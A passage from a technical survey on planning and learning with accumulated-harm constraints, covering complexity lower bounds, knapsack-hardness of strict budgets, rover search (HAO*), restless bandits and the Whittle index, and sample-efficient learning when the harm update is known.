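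This exponential growth is known as the *curse of dimensionality*. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, prove that for a broad class of continuous problems no algorithm avoids it in the worst case. Their states have k coordinates between 0 and 1, and their actions have m. The next state is random, with a probability density that is Lipschitz, as is the cost. An algorithm may ask for the cost or the density at any points it chooses, and it has to return values within ε of the true optimum for every problem of this kind. In the worst case it needs at least a constant times

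1 / ((1 − γ)² · ε)^(2k+m)

queries. The exponent counts the coordinates in a query about the density, which specifies a current state, a next state and an action. When there is only one action, m drops out. The exponent is then 2k, and a short list of actions, such as rest, moderate work and intense work, does not change it.

The proof divides the space of possible queries into cells of width δ. An algorithm that makes too few queries leaves many cells unexamined. Chow and Tsitsiklis construct a second problem that differs from the first only in those cells, where it slightly raises the probability of moving to better states and lowers the probability of moving to worse ones. The algorithm receives the same answers in both problems, so it returns the same values, but the true values differ by an amount proportional to δ. If this difference exceeds 2ε, the algorithm's error must exceed ε in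 at least one problem.

In the basic construction, the difference is proportional to δ/(1 − γ), which gives a bound with (1 − γ) in place of (1 − γ)². This smaller bound applies when all states and actions share a minimum probability of leading to the same next states, so that the effect of the starting point soon disappears. Without this condition, the process can remain in a high-penalty region indefinitely, so a tiny hidden chance of escape is worth more. Existing methods match both bounds up to a constant factor.

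The theorem concerns the value function. The original paper claimed that the same bounds apply to finding a near-optimal policy. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) withdrew the short argument for this claim in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, but they still consider the claim very likely to be true.

A computed harm level does not fit the theorem exactly, because it has no probability density. Given h, s and a, the next level is a single known number, so the planner does not have to search for likely next levels. This removes k of the 2k coordinates, which is also why a sweep takes much less computation with the harm update than with the full table. To halve the error with three harm variables, a planner with a known harm update needs about 8 times as many grid points, whereas under the theorem the number of queries grows by a factor of 64.

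The growth is still exponential, because a similar argument works for the damage function alone. If damage is known only to be Lipschitz, it could have a small bump between the points the planner has examined, and ruling out such bumps takes a number of points that grows exponentially with k. Real damage functions rarely have hidden bumps, and a planner that uses more information about their shape may need far fewer points.

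### Random grids

The lower bound applies to algorithms that must succeed every time. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, accepts a small chance of failure instead, and considers problems with finitely many actions. His planner draws N states at random and keeps this sample for the whole computation. The expected value after action a in state x is then a weighted average over the sample,

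Σ wᵢ · V(xᵢ), where wᵢ = p(xᵢ | x, a) / Σ p(xⱼ | x, a),

and p is the density of the next state. If p is smooth enough, the number of sample points needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

With a deterministic harm update, this method fails at the first step because all the probability sits on one next level, which a random sample has zero probability of containing. Every weight is then zero divided by zero. *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* (Bray, 2022) discusses a milder version of this difficulty, which Rust had called the needle in the haystack problem. If the density has a sharp spike, the sample may contain no point near it, and the estimate is then poor.

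The designer could create a density by adding artificial noise to the harm update. Suppose the noise spreads each new level evenly over an interval of width 0.1. To have an average of ten sample points within the range of the noise, the planner needs 100 points per base state for one harm variable, 1,000 for two and 10,000 for three. The sample grows tenfold with each added variable, as a grid with ten levels per variable would. The noise also blurs thresholds, as interpolation does.

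Bray shows that this growth is not specific to artificial noise. Rust's method requires the density to stay below some polynomial in the number of variables. If the current state and action confine each of 20 variables to half its range, the variables together lie in a region that fills only 1/2²⁰ of the space. The density there must average at least 2²⁰, or about a million, and a random point has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing there. Bray proves that when the method works for d variables, only about log(d) of them can depend meaningfully on the past. The rest must behave almost like fresh random draws at every step. *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) extends this limit to samples drawn from any other distribution.

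Daily demand or the weather might be nearly independent of past values, but an accumulated harm level depends on the past by definition. Random grids may therefore help with a large base state, but not with many harm variables. Bray's theorem describes what happens as the number of variables grows without limit, so it does not establish how well a random grid performs with two or three harm variables and real noise.

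### One strict budget is as hard as packing a knapsack

Planning with accumulated harm can take a long time even without rounding errors or randomness, because a budget that must hold at every moment of every run can make the problem hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this with the *knapsack problem*, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight does not exceed a given capacity.

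The construction has one base state, two actions and one step per item. At step i, the agent either skips item i or takes it, which earns the item's value and causes harm equal to its weight. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a set of items, and because the harm budget equals the knapsack's capacity, the policy stays within budget exactly when those items fit. Randomising does not help, because wherever a randomised policy might choose between several actions, the agent can take the one with the highest expected value. This loses no reward, and it cannot break the budget, since the original policy could already have produced every resulting run.

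For a worker who doesn't recover, the items are optional tasks. Suppose the harm budget is 10, and three tasks cause harm of 6, 5 and 5 and earn 7, 5 and 5. The first task earns the most per unit of harm, but accepting it leaves no room for either of the others, so the agent earns only 7. It would earn 10 by accepting the other two. To decide about one task, the agent has to consider how the remaining tasks would fill the budget.

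Deciding whether an agent with a strict budget can earn at least a given amount is NP-complete, as is the knapsack problem. One can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means the time grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description. But a method that always finds a solution in polynomial time would also solve, in polynomial time, a large class of other problems for which nobody has found such a method.

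With two strict budgets, even finding a policy that obeys them is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show this with the *partition problem*, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Suppose an agent must assign each task in a series to one of two workers. Task i causes harm xᵢ to whoever does it, and each worker can tolerate at most half of the total harm. Every task must be assigned, so each worker must receive exactly half, and a schedule that obeys both budgets exists only if the numbers can be split equally. The same proof rules out efficient approximation of the best value, because an approximate solution would also have to obey both budgets.

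This difficulty does not arise with one budget, because the planner can work backwards to find the least harmful policy and check whether it stays within the limit. The proof for two budgets also depends on requiring someone to do every task. If the agent may always choose rest, which causes no harm, a permitted policy is easy to find. Finding the best one is still NP-hard, since the knapsack problem is a special case, but this proof no longer rules out good approximations.

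### Why few digits or a small overshoot make planning feasible

The hardness comes from harm values with many digits. If 50 tasks cause harm of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every set of tasks has a different total, so there are 2⁵⁰ totals, or about a quadrillion. If the harm of each task is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the total can't exceed 150, so there are at most 151 totals. Many different sets of tasks then lead to the same total, and the planner has to solve the rest of the problem only once for each total.

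McMahan and Zhu show that planning takes time proportional to

T · S² · A · n · D,

where S is the number of base states, A the number of actions, n the number of different costs that one action can have at a given step, and D the level count. The policy needs memory proportional to T · S · D. For the scheduling example without recovery, the 11 exact levels give 660,000 units of work over 50 steps. A grid with 801 levels takes about 48 million, which is still a fraction of a second.

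All of the exponential growth comes from D. With M budgets, the earlier bound on D for costs of b binary digits becomes (T · 2^(b+1))^M. For a fixed number of budgets, the time is therefore polynomial in everything except b. Computer scientists call such a problem *fixed-parameter tractable*, because it stays manageable while one parameter, here the precision b, is small. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of budgets. For 50 steps and two binary digits, it rises from 400 for one budget to 160,000 for two and 64 million for three.

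If the costs have many digits, rounding them down and permitting a small overshoot limits the number of levels. When all costs are positive and the overshoot may be a fraction ε of the budget B, the levels are spaced εB/T apart and about T/ε of them are enough. McMahan and Zhu's time bound for one budget is then proportional to T³/ε², which covers random costs with many possible values. For M budgets, it is proportional to T^(2M+1)/ε^(2M). Permitting an overshoot also avoids the hardness of planning with two budgets, because the planner no longer has to find an exactly equal division.

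This requires a limit on the harm from a single step. If some actions cause harm far greater than the budget and others remove equally large amounts, the number of relevant totals can again be enormous. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning is NP-hard in this case even if some overshoot is allowed. The driving example meets the requirement because a car can't burn more fuel on one road than its tank holds.

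### Measured running times

The exact and approximate methods differ noticeably in speed even on tiny problems. McMahan and Zhu timed both on the same kind of random one-state problem they used to compare rewards. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. Random costs almost never produce the same total twice, so the planner had to handle up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals, and McMahan and Zhu estimated that the work for this horizon scales as about 30 · (2¹⁵)². At that rate of growth, 20 steps would take nearly a day.

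The running times for the approximate method are the slowest of ten trials at each horizon from 10 to 100 steps. With ε = 0.1, the running time grew roughly with the cube of the horizon and reached about 2 seconds at 100 steps. With ε = 1, which allows the agent to accumulate twice its budget, no trial took longer than 0.0008 seconds.

The result for ε = 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the method rounded every cost down to zero and had no harm left to track. Every cost was below 1, and with a budget of 100, the spacing εB/T was 1 at a horizon of 100 steps and larger at shorter ones. No policy could have exceeded the budget in any of these timing trials, since costs below 1 can't total more than 100 over 100 steps. McMahan and Zhu chose this budget to maximize the number of totals, which makes sense for measuring speed. The 2-second result is a fair measure of the work with about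 a thousand levels, but it comes from a problem with a single base state.

### Keeping the budget and giving up a little reward

A designer who uses this method has to accept a small overshoot or plan with a smaller budget, which can greatly reduce the agent's reward. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a method that avoids both problems when there is a single budget. It never exceeds the budget, and its expected reward is at most ε below the best a deterministic policy can achieve.

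The method adds a different variable to the state. Instead of the harm so far, the agent keeps track of a *value demand* v, the expected reward that it still has to earn. When it takes action a in state s, it also sets a new demand v_{s′} for every possible next state s′, such that

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v_{s′} ≥ v.

For every state and demand, the planner finds the least harmful way to meet the demand. It then selects the highest initial demand whose harm stays within the budget.

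This helps because the planner can round the demands and leave the harm exact. In the earlier case with two jobs that earn 1 each, a safety margin ruled out the second job, although both jobs together fitted into the harm budget of 0.8. With value demands, the planner calculates that meeting a demand of 2 causes harm of exactly 0.8, so the agent does both jobs. If each job causes harm of 0.401, meeting a demand of 2 causes harm of 0.802, which is over the budget, and the planner correctly chooses a demand of 1.

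The difficulty moves to the choice of new demands. With 20 possible next states and 100 possible demands for each, a single action comes with 100²⁰ combinations, and choosing among them is itself a kind of knapsack problem. McMahan's planner goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the reward promised so far, which keeps the number of cases small. The total time is at most proportional to

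T⁷ · S⁵ · A · r_max³ / ε³,

where r_max is the largest reward of a single step. This is polynomial, but for the scheduling example with r_max = 1 and ε = 1 it comes to about 7.5 · 10¹⁸, compared with 48 million for the grid of 801 harm levels. McMahan describes a refinement that reduces the time considerably, and a worst-case bound may be far above the actual work. Even so, the method is most attractive when harm comes in a few large amounts, because a smaller budget then loses the most reward.

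It also applies to limits on expected harm when the designer doesn't want the agent to randomise. Finding the best randomised policy under such a limit is easy, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, and whether an efficient approximation existed was an open question for nearly 25 years.

The method also works for some limits on recovering harm. Below the ceiling, a dose at step t adds λ^(T−t) times its size to the level at the end of the task. Since costs may differ from step to step, the designer can limit the final level by counting this amount as a cost when the dose occurs. The method does not apply as directly to a limit at every moment, because the share of a dose that remains depends on when one checks the level.

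McMahan's method can't handle two strict budgets at once, or a limit that the agent may break with some small probability. Both problems are provably impossible to approximate efficiently in general, unless the agent may exceed the limits slightly. However, McMahan suggests that special cases with several budgets may be easier.

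## Planning faster by using the structure of harm

The hardness results above describe worst cases, but most harm levels behave more regularly. If the agent must keep workers below a threshold, the planner can ignore every level above it. Over much of the scale, a little more fatigue doesn't change what a worker can do. The best action may change only once or twice between a rested worker and an exhausted one, and one worker's fatigue rarely tires another. A planner can save time and memory in each of these cases, but some kinds of harm violate the assumptions this requires.

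### Leaving out levels the agent never reaches

McMahan and Zhu list the totals that the agent may have reached at each step and pair each total with the base state in which it can occur. The planner then works backwards through the lists and solves the Bellman equation only for these pairs.

Ideally, the lists would contain only pairs that can occur under a policy that stays within budget to the end, but these pairs are hard to identify in advance. The forward pass rules out only actions that could break the budget immediately, so the lists can include dead ends, where every action could break it. McMahan and Zhu prove that the lists contain exactly the right pairs if the agent always has an action that causes no harm, such as resting.

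In the scheduling example, this saves little. If the worker must stay below 0.8, intense work three times in a row is the only forbidden sequence in the first three steps, so 26 of 27 levels remain. On a grid with Δ = 0.005 and rounding down, the agent can eventually reach all 160 levels below 0.8. The planner therefore leaves out only 41 of the 201 levels, which removes about half of all combinations for three workers. If injury is instead a penalty the agent may accept, this saving disappears.

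Reachability saves far more when there are many base states and most of them are out of reach. Meuleau, Benazera and colleagues (2014), in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains*, use this in HAO\*, an algorithm they developed for planetary rovers. A rover has limited time and battery power, and the amount of each that an action will use can't be predicted exactly. The rover usually can't visit every rock of interest, so its plan has to depend on how much time and energy remain. These remaining amounts correspond to the unused part of a harm budget.

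HAO\* keeps one node for each base state it has come across, with a value for every amount of remaining time and energy. Where it has not yet searched, it uses an optimistic estimate, which is essentially the total reward of all goals that the rover has not achieved. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find the plan that looks best under the current values and estimates.
2. Follow this plan to situations that the search has not examined, and add the results of every action the rover can afford there.
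3. Update the values from these situations back to the start.

The search ends when the best plan no longer leads to any unexamined situation. This plan is optimal because its value is at least as high as the estimate for every alternative, and the estimates never understate what an alternative could achieve. If the designer stops the search early, the loss is at most the part of the plan's value that still comes from estimates.

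Meuleau and colleagues tested HAO\* on four problems in a NASA simulation of a rover. The largest came from a real demonstration in October 2004.

| Problem | Possible base states | Reachable from the start | Generated by HAO\* | In the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover1 | 1.1 billion | 613 | 234 | 50 |
| Rover2 | 2.2 trillion | 5,255 | 1,068 | 48 |
| Rover3 | 560 trillion | 20,393 | 2,430 | 43 |
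| Rover4 | 2.3 quadrillion | 22,866 | 4,321 | 44 |

Most of the reduction comes from reachability alone. The first column overstates this reduction because it counts every combination of the model's yes-or-no variables, and few of these variables can be true together. The optimistic estimates then reduce the number of base states by a further factor of 2.6 to 8.4.

Generating fewer states does not always save time, because HAO\* has to update its values repeatedly. On the smallest problem, HAO\* had no clear advantage over an exhaustive search, which generates every reachable state and solves the problem once. On Rover2, the exhaustive search took several times longer than HAO\*. On the two largest problems, Meuleau and colleagues had to interrupt the runs that came close to exhaustive search.

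This method has trouble with recovery. Meuleau and colleagues assume that nothing replenishes the resources and that every action uses at least a minimum amount of one of them, so the rover can never return to the same situation. *An AO\* Algorithm for Planning with Continuous Resources* (Benazera, Brafman and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier version of the algorithm that even discards any action that returns the rover to an earlier base state, since arriving there with fewer resources cannot help. But a tired worker rests in order to return to the same base state with less fatigue, so this shortcut could remove rest from the plan.

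If the task has a fixed number of steps, the planner can treat time as the resource that is never replenished, so no state repeats exactly and the search still ends. A task without a fixed end requires a search that allows loops, which Meuleau and colleagues leave to future work.

### Storing the value in pieces

Many of the reachable levels have the same value. Suppose moderate work earns 1, rest earns nothing, intense work is not available, and the worker must stay below 0.8. With three steps left, a worker below 0.726 can do moderate work at every step and earn 3. A worker between 0.726 and 0.8 needs one rest and earns 2. Two values and one boundary, which is close to the 0.8 threshold, therefore describe the whole value function. A uniform grid with Δ = 0.005 would store the value 3 at 146 levels.

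Intense work adds boundaries at lower harm levels because it can take the worker past 0.8 from much further below. The values below are for intense work that earns 2.

| Steps left | Value at each harm level below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 below 0.556, then 1 up to 0.778, then 0 |
| 2 | 4 below 0.284, then 3 up to 0.531, then 2 up to 0.753, then 1 |
| 3 | 5 below 0.257, then 4 up to 0.503, then 3 up to 0.726, then 2 |

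The planner can calculate these boundaries exactly. If the value changes at harm level b in the next step, then the value of a given action changes at (b − dose)/0.9 in the current step, because the action moves harm from that level to b. For example, the boundary at 0.556 with one step left becomes a boundary at 0.284 for intense work with two steps left. The planner chooses the best action in each interval and merges neighbouring intervals that have the same value.

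The planner stores one value for each of these intervals but, unlike with a coarse grid, calculates the next harm level from the exact current one. The level therefore can't get stuck the way it did under moderate work when the planner rounded it down to a multiple of 0.1.

Feng, Dearden and colleagues (2012) extend this idea to several variables in *Dynamic Programming for Structured Continuous Markov Decision Problems*. Their planner divides the continuous part of the state into rectangles. The method requires that each action have finitely many outcomes, and that each outcome either shift every state in a rectangle by the same amount or send them all to a single state. If rewards are constant on each rectangle, values stay constant on rectangles after every Bellman update. In a second version, rewards are linear on each rectangle, and the value there is the largest of several linear functions.

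Additive harm fits these assumptions because a dose shifts the harm level by a fixed amount. Proportional recovery also shrinks the intervals. Their model does not include this shrinking, but the formula for the boundaries shows that the number of pieces stays finite. Random doses are harder to handle if they can take any value in a range, because the planner then has to replace the range with a finite list. Its solution is exact only for that approximate model.

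Whether the method saves time depends on the number of continuous variables. Feng and colleagues compared it with a uniform grid on small rover problems with 11 discrete states. With one continuous variable, the method was slower in every test because handling the pieces took more time than it saved. With two variables and constant rewards, it was faster. With three, the uniform grid did not finish within three hours when it had more than 80 levels per variable. The version with linear rewards also scaled better than the grid, but with three variables it ran out of memory at 140 levels.

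This method therefore probably helps little when an agent has a single harm level, but it becomes useful when there are several. Even then, the number of pieces can grow quickly. In a toy problem with two rocks, Meuleau and colleagues needed 3,476 pieces to represent the value of the starting state for all amounts of time and energy.

If the boundaries are hard to calculate, the planner can search for them by solving the problem on a coarse grid, splitting some of the cells, and repeating until the approximation is good enough. It can split cells where the value changes sharply or where neighbouring points have different best actions, which may be different places. For example, with two steps left, the value falls from 4 to 3 at 0.284, but intense work is a best action on both sides. The best action has to change only at 0.556 and 0.778. Splitting only where the action changes produces a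 smaller grid, but an inaccurate value elsewhere can still lead to a wrong decision at an earlier step.

### When more harm means more caution

In the scheduling example with these rewards, the agent can choose intense work below a harm level of 0.556, moderate work up to 0.778, and rest above that, at least when no more than three steps remain. If the best policy always becomes more cautious as the harm level rises, the planner only needs to find two switching levels for each base state. With 20 base states, it stores 40 numbers instead of an action for each of 4,020 augmented states.

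The best policy has this order under the following conditions:

- The agent can choose any dose in a range, and each further unit of dose earns no more than the one before.
- Each further unit of harm causes at least as much damage as the one before.
- The harm update is λh + dose, without a ceiling.
- Neither the harm level nor the dose affects how the base state changes.

If two workers have different harm levels and each follows their best schedule, a third worker whose level is halfway between theirs could receive the average of their doses at every step. The third worker's harm level would then always be the average of the other two, and the total reward minus damage would be at least the average of theirs. As h rises, the value function therefore falls at a constant or increasing rate. An extra unit of work earns the same reward at every harm level, but at a higher level it causes at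 least as much damage and reduces future value by at least as much. If the extra unit is not worth doing at one level, it is not worth doing at any higher level. The argument also covers a strict limit on h, because the average of two permitted schedules is also permitted.

Having only three possible doses violates the first condition and can reverse the order. Suppose two steps are left. Intense work earns 3 now and 10 at the next step, while moderate work earns 1 at either. At a level of 0.6, the agent should rest, because resting lowers the level to 0.54 and makes intense work safe at the next step. At 0.65, resting lowers the level only to 0.585, which is still too high for intense work, so the agent has no reason to rest. It should choose moderate work at both steps, which means it works harder now than it would at 0.6.

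Harm that the agent can no longer prevent has a similar effect. Suppose the agent receives a large fixed penalty at every step that ends with h at 0.8 or above. Rest multiplies h by 0.9, so a worker whose h is above 0.889 will still be above the threshold after resting. With one step left, the agent receives the penalty whatever it does, so it chooses intense work. Few designers would want this, and they can prevent it with a penalty that keeps rising steeply above the threshold.

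*Harm feedback*, in which harm changes how the person responds, can also make an agent less cautious. Suppose that lost trust h is the probability that a customer leaves after the current step, and that a customer who stays is worth 10 in future business. A lie earns 1 immediately and halves the remaining trust, 1 − h. Ignoring recovery, the expected return is 10(1 − h) for honesty and 1 + 5(1 − h) for lying. Lying is more profitable when h is above 0.8, because there is little future business left to lose. A planner limited to policies that grow more cautious as harm rises could not find this policy. A designer who still prefers the cautious policy should state that preference as a penalty or a constraint.

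### Planning for each person separately

With ten workers and 100 harm levels for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations of harm levels. The planner can avoid enumerating them if the problem is *weakly coupled*, meaning that each person's state depends only on how the agent treats that person, and people are linked only through a shared resource. A separate fatigue limit for each worker does not link the workers, because each limit is part of only one worker's planning problem.

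A *restless bandit* is a standard model for an agent that can send at most K messages per step to N people. At each step, the agent chooses which people, called *arms*, to act on. The bandit is restless because people also change when the agent leaves them alone, for example by recovering. *Networked Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Mobile Interventions* (2022) notes that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard in general, which probably makes it harder than the NP-complete problems discussed earlier.

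The planner can make the problem easier by charging a price μ for each message instead of enforcing the limit. Each person then becomes a separate planning problem. If V_i(μ) is the best value for person i at this price, then for any μ of at least zero,

best total value ≤ Σ V_i(μ) + μK/(1 − γ).

A policy that obeys the limit sends at most K messages per step, so its discounted penalties total at most μK/(1 − γ), and the last term adds this amount back. The planner searches for the value of μ that gives the lowest bound. At the speed assumed earlier, solving one worker's problem with 100 harm levels takes about 0.1 seconds, so solving it for ten workers takes about a second for each value of μ.

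At a given price, however, more than K people may qualify for a message at the same step, so the agent needs a way to rank them. The *Whittle index* of a person's current state is the price at which sending a message and not sending one are equally good. The agent sends messages to the K people with the highest indices. For this to work, the problem has to be *indexable*, which means that as the price rises, the agent stops sending messages in more and more states and never resumes in any of them. Otherwise, a state could have more than one index.

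A simple case of habituation shows why the index differs from the immediate benefit. Suppose a message succeeds with probability 0.6 if the person received none at the previous step, and 0.2 if they received one, so one step without a message restores the probability to 0.6.

For a rested person, the index is 0.6. With a charge of 0.6 per message, sending one at every second step earns nothing overall, the same as never sending one. For a person who has just received a message, the index is −0.2, even though another message would succeed a fifth of the time. It is negative because sending a message at every step produces 0.2 successes per step, while sending one at every second step produces 0.3. The two schedules would be equally good, at 0.4 per step, only if the agent received 0.2 for each message. The agent should therefore leave some messages unsent if there aren't enough rested people.

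With 100 people and 30 messages per step, the joint problem has 2¹⁰⁰ states, while each person's problem has two. Under the index policy, at least 70 people are always rested, and the policy averages 18 successes per step. No policy can do better, because no message has more than a 60% chance of success.

The index can also perform very badly, even when the problem is indexable. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) gives examples from mobile health programmes in which the optimal reward is at least (1 − ε)/(1 − γ) times that of the index policy, for any ε between 0 and 1 and any number of patients. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is a factor of 90. Indexability alone therefore does not guarantee that the relative loss disappears as the number of people grows, although *Networked Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Mobile Interventions* describes the index as asymptotically optimal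 for indexable problems.

Two patients and one message per step are enough to produce this ratio. The first patient yields a reward of 1 for the first message and nothing afterwards. The second yields 0.9 for every message but drops out permanently after one step without a message. Their indices are 1 and 0.9, so the agent chooses the first patient, loses the second, and earns 1 in total. It could have earned 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 by sending every message to the second. The index of 0.9 is the correct break-even charge per message for the second patient, but it does not reflect how much the agent loses by making that patient wait.

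Recovery greatly reduces the loss in this case. If the second patient is unavailable for one step and then returns, the index policy earns about 89.2 instead of 90. The index policy is therefore riskiest when neglect or harm is permanent. A designer can check a particular problem by simulating the index policy and comparing its value with the upper bound from the price. Apart from simulation error, the policy's loss is at most the difference between the two.

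The method no longer applies when people affect one another directly. *Networked Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Mobile Interventions* notes that the Whittle index and related methods assume that only budgets link the arms. If customers warn each other about a company's lies, one lie raises the level of lost trust for several customers at once, and planning for each customer separately underestimates the harm.

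## Learning from data when the harm update is known

A planner needs the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). If they are unknown, the agent has to estimate them from experience, which is often harder to get than computation because each observation takes up part of a real shift or treatment. Adding a harm level can multiply the number of states by several hundred, but it doesn't have to multiply the amount of data needed if the agent knows the harm update and harm does not affect how the base state changes.

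### Counting visits with and without the harm level

Under these two conditions, the transition rule for augmented states from the first section splits into two factors:

P(s′, h′ | s, h, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · 1[h′ = f(h, s, a)],

where the second factor is 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The agent can calculate the second factor, so it has to learn only the first, which does not contain h. Each time it takes action a in base state s, it therefore learns about that action at every harm level at once.

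In the scheduling example, on a grid with 201 harm levels, a learner that counts next states separately for each combination of s, h and a has 20 · 201 · 3 = 12,060 combinations to track. A learner that ignores h keeps counts for only 20 · 3 = 60 pairs of s and a.

Suppose both learners observe the same 12,060 steps, spread evenly over the combinations. The learner with separate counts has one observation per combination, which is far too few to estimate a probability well. The learner with shared counts has 201 observations per pair. The standard error of a probability estimated from n observations is at most 0.5/√n, which is about 0.035 for n = 201. To reach the same accuracy, the learner with separate counts would need 201 times as many steps, or about 2.4 million.

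Real data are spread unevenly across harm levels, which makes separate counts even less practical. An agent that keeps workers below the threshold of 0.8 collects no data above it. With separate counts, it would have to exhaust workers to learn how the workplace changes when they are exhausted, whereas shared counts let it use observations of rested workers.

Knowing the harm update also lets the agent avoid injuries while it learns. Before observing anything, it can rule out every action that would take the worker to the threshold, and rest is always safe while the worker is below the threshold. McMahan and Zhu describe learning without ever breaking the limit as an open question for their more general problem, in which the agent may not know the costs in advance and may not have a safe action.

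### The price of a generic learning algorithm

Once McMahan and Zhu have added the running total to the state, any standard learning algorithm can solve a problem with a strict budget. They choose an existing one called BPI-UCBVI and derive a bound on its *sample complexity*, the number of interactions it needs to learn a policy of a stated quality with high probability. To come within α of the best value with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at most a number proportional to

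T³ · S · A · D · log(1/δ) / α²,

apart from logarithmic factors, with T, S, A and D as in their bound on planning time.

The bound is proportional to the level count D because the algorithm treats each of the S · D augmented states as something new to explore. If the worker doesn't recover, replacing the 11 exact levels with a grid of 801 raises the bound by a factor of 73, although the workplace is the same.

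The rounding-down method has the same problem. Its number of harm levels grows with T²/ε, where ε is the permitted overshoot, so the sample bound grows with T⁵ instead of T³. Halving the permitted overshoot doubles the bound, even though a finer grid should require only more computation, not more samples.

This upper bound applies to one generic algorithm, so it does not prove that learning requires this much data. In McMahan and Zhu's model, the next base state and the cost may be random, but their probabilities depend only on s and a. A learner could therefore share observations across all running totals, even if it also had to estimate the costs. Yu and colleagues describe a 2021 algorithm by Xiaoyu Chen, Jiachen Hu and others that uses this structure for episodes with limited budgets. Its *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy, grows with the square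 root of the number of interactions, and the regret's dependence on S and A is close to optimal. The algorithm's computation still grows exponentially with the number of budgets.

### Learning with more harm levels than steps

Yu and colleagues' algorithm needs shared counts because it has far more harm levels than steps. The agent acts for T steps without a reset and does not know the transition probabilities. Each action has a known reward between 0 and 1 and a known constraint value g between −1 and 1. The long-run average of g must be at least 0.

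The added variable z starts at 0 and records the accumulated violation. After each step, the agent sets z′ = z − g(s, a) and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 1/√T. A positive z means the agent has violated the limit on balance so far, and a negative z means it has built up a surplus.

The agent then learns from the reshaped reward

r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′).

This is the telescoping penalty from the first section, with Φ as the damage function. Yu and colleagues use a *Huber potential*, which is quadratic at first and then linear:

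- Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) for 0 < z ≤ W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) for z > W

The paper sets W = √T. For T = 10,000 and Λ = 10, the penalty for one more unit of violation is 0.05 at z = 0, about 5 at z = 50, and 10 at any z above 100. With a purely quadratic potential, the penalty for a single step would keep rising with z and could become too large for the regret bound.

The maximum slope Λ is 2/σ, where σ is a known margin by which some policy can exceed the required average of g. An earlier result implies that the agent gains at most 1/σ in reward per unit by which it violates the limit, apart from random fluctuations. The full penalty is twice that, so it outweighs the reward gained from a large violation.

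The algorithm divides the task into √T episodes of √T steps each. Before each episode, it estimates P(s′ | s, a) from all earlier visits to (s, a), regardless of z, and solves the Bellman equation backwards for every base state and every z. It adds a bonus of β/√N(s, a) to the value of each action, where N(s, a) is the number of visits and β is a constant, so the agent tries actions it has rarely taken. The bonus is the same for every z because the agent can calculate how z changes. For each z, the algorithm also limits how much the values of different base states can differ, which prevents estimation errors from growing with the length of the episode.

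With high probability, both the regret and the total violation are then at most proportional to

S² · A · √T,

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The average loss and the average violation per step therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√T. No algorithm can improve on √T for both together, except by logarithmic factors. The number of harm levels does not appear in the bound. If the learner had treated every augmented state as a separate base state, S² would have included the square of the number of levels. The bound would then have exceeded T, which is more than any agent can lose in T steps.

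The proof first shows that the regret measured with the reshaped reward is at most of order √T. Because the penalties telescope, the ordinary regret plus the final value of Φ(z) has the same bound, and since Φ is never negative, so does the ordinary regret alone. Bounding the violation takes another step, because an agent that breaks the limit can earn more than the best permitted policy, and its negative regret could offset a large final penalty. That extra reward is at most about 1/σ per unit of violation, which is half the maximum slope of Φ, so the violation is also at most of order √T.

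Earlier algorithms for these problems either had bounds that grew with T^(2/3) or required a planning step with no known efficient method. After a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, though this comparison ignores the constants, which may be large. The new algorithm requires σ in advance, as well as how much the starting state can affect the total reward and the total of g under the best policy.

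### Where the cost went

The algorithm saves data but needs more computation. The variable z runs from −2T to 2T in steps of 1/√T, which gives up to 4T^(3/2) + 1 levels. For T = 32,000, there are about 22.9 million levels. The agent can visit at most 32,000 of them, but the algorithm computes values for all of them in every episode, so its total computation is of order S²A·T^(5/2). With 20 base states and three actions, this comes to about 8.8 · 10¹⁴ multiplications, which would take ten days at a billion per second, for a task that lasts less than nine hours if the agent takes one step per second.

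Much of this work is unnecessary. During an episode of √T steps, z changes by at most about √T. If z starts below −√T, the penalty stays at zero for the whole episode. If it starts above 2√T, the slope of the penalty is constant. In both regions, the best actions do not depend on z, so the planner needs separate levels only between −√T and 2√T, which takes about 3T levels. In this example, that reduces the computation from ten days to about an hour.

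Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a chain of eight states with two actions, in which the action with the higher reward in the early states works against the limit. They ran it for 32,000 steps, repeated this 10 times, and compared it with four alternatives:

- Their algorithm's regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps.
- An earlier algorithm by two of the same authors, which adjusts a penalty weight, had higher regret and higher violation.
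- An algorithm by Liyu Chen, Jain and Luo from 2022 earned more than the best permitted policy, but only because its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps.
- The violation of an algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff from 2023 also grew in proportion to the number of steps.

The fourth alternative was a random policy. Yu and colleagues also reduced the exploration bonuses, and their algorithm still performed well. Every alternative, however, failed on regret or violation at some setting.

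The problem was small, and its constraint values were exact multiples of the grid spacing, so rounding caused no error. The experiment did not include a version of the algorithm with separate counts for each z, so it does not measure how much data the shared counts saved.

### Learning to avoid the worst runs

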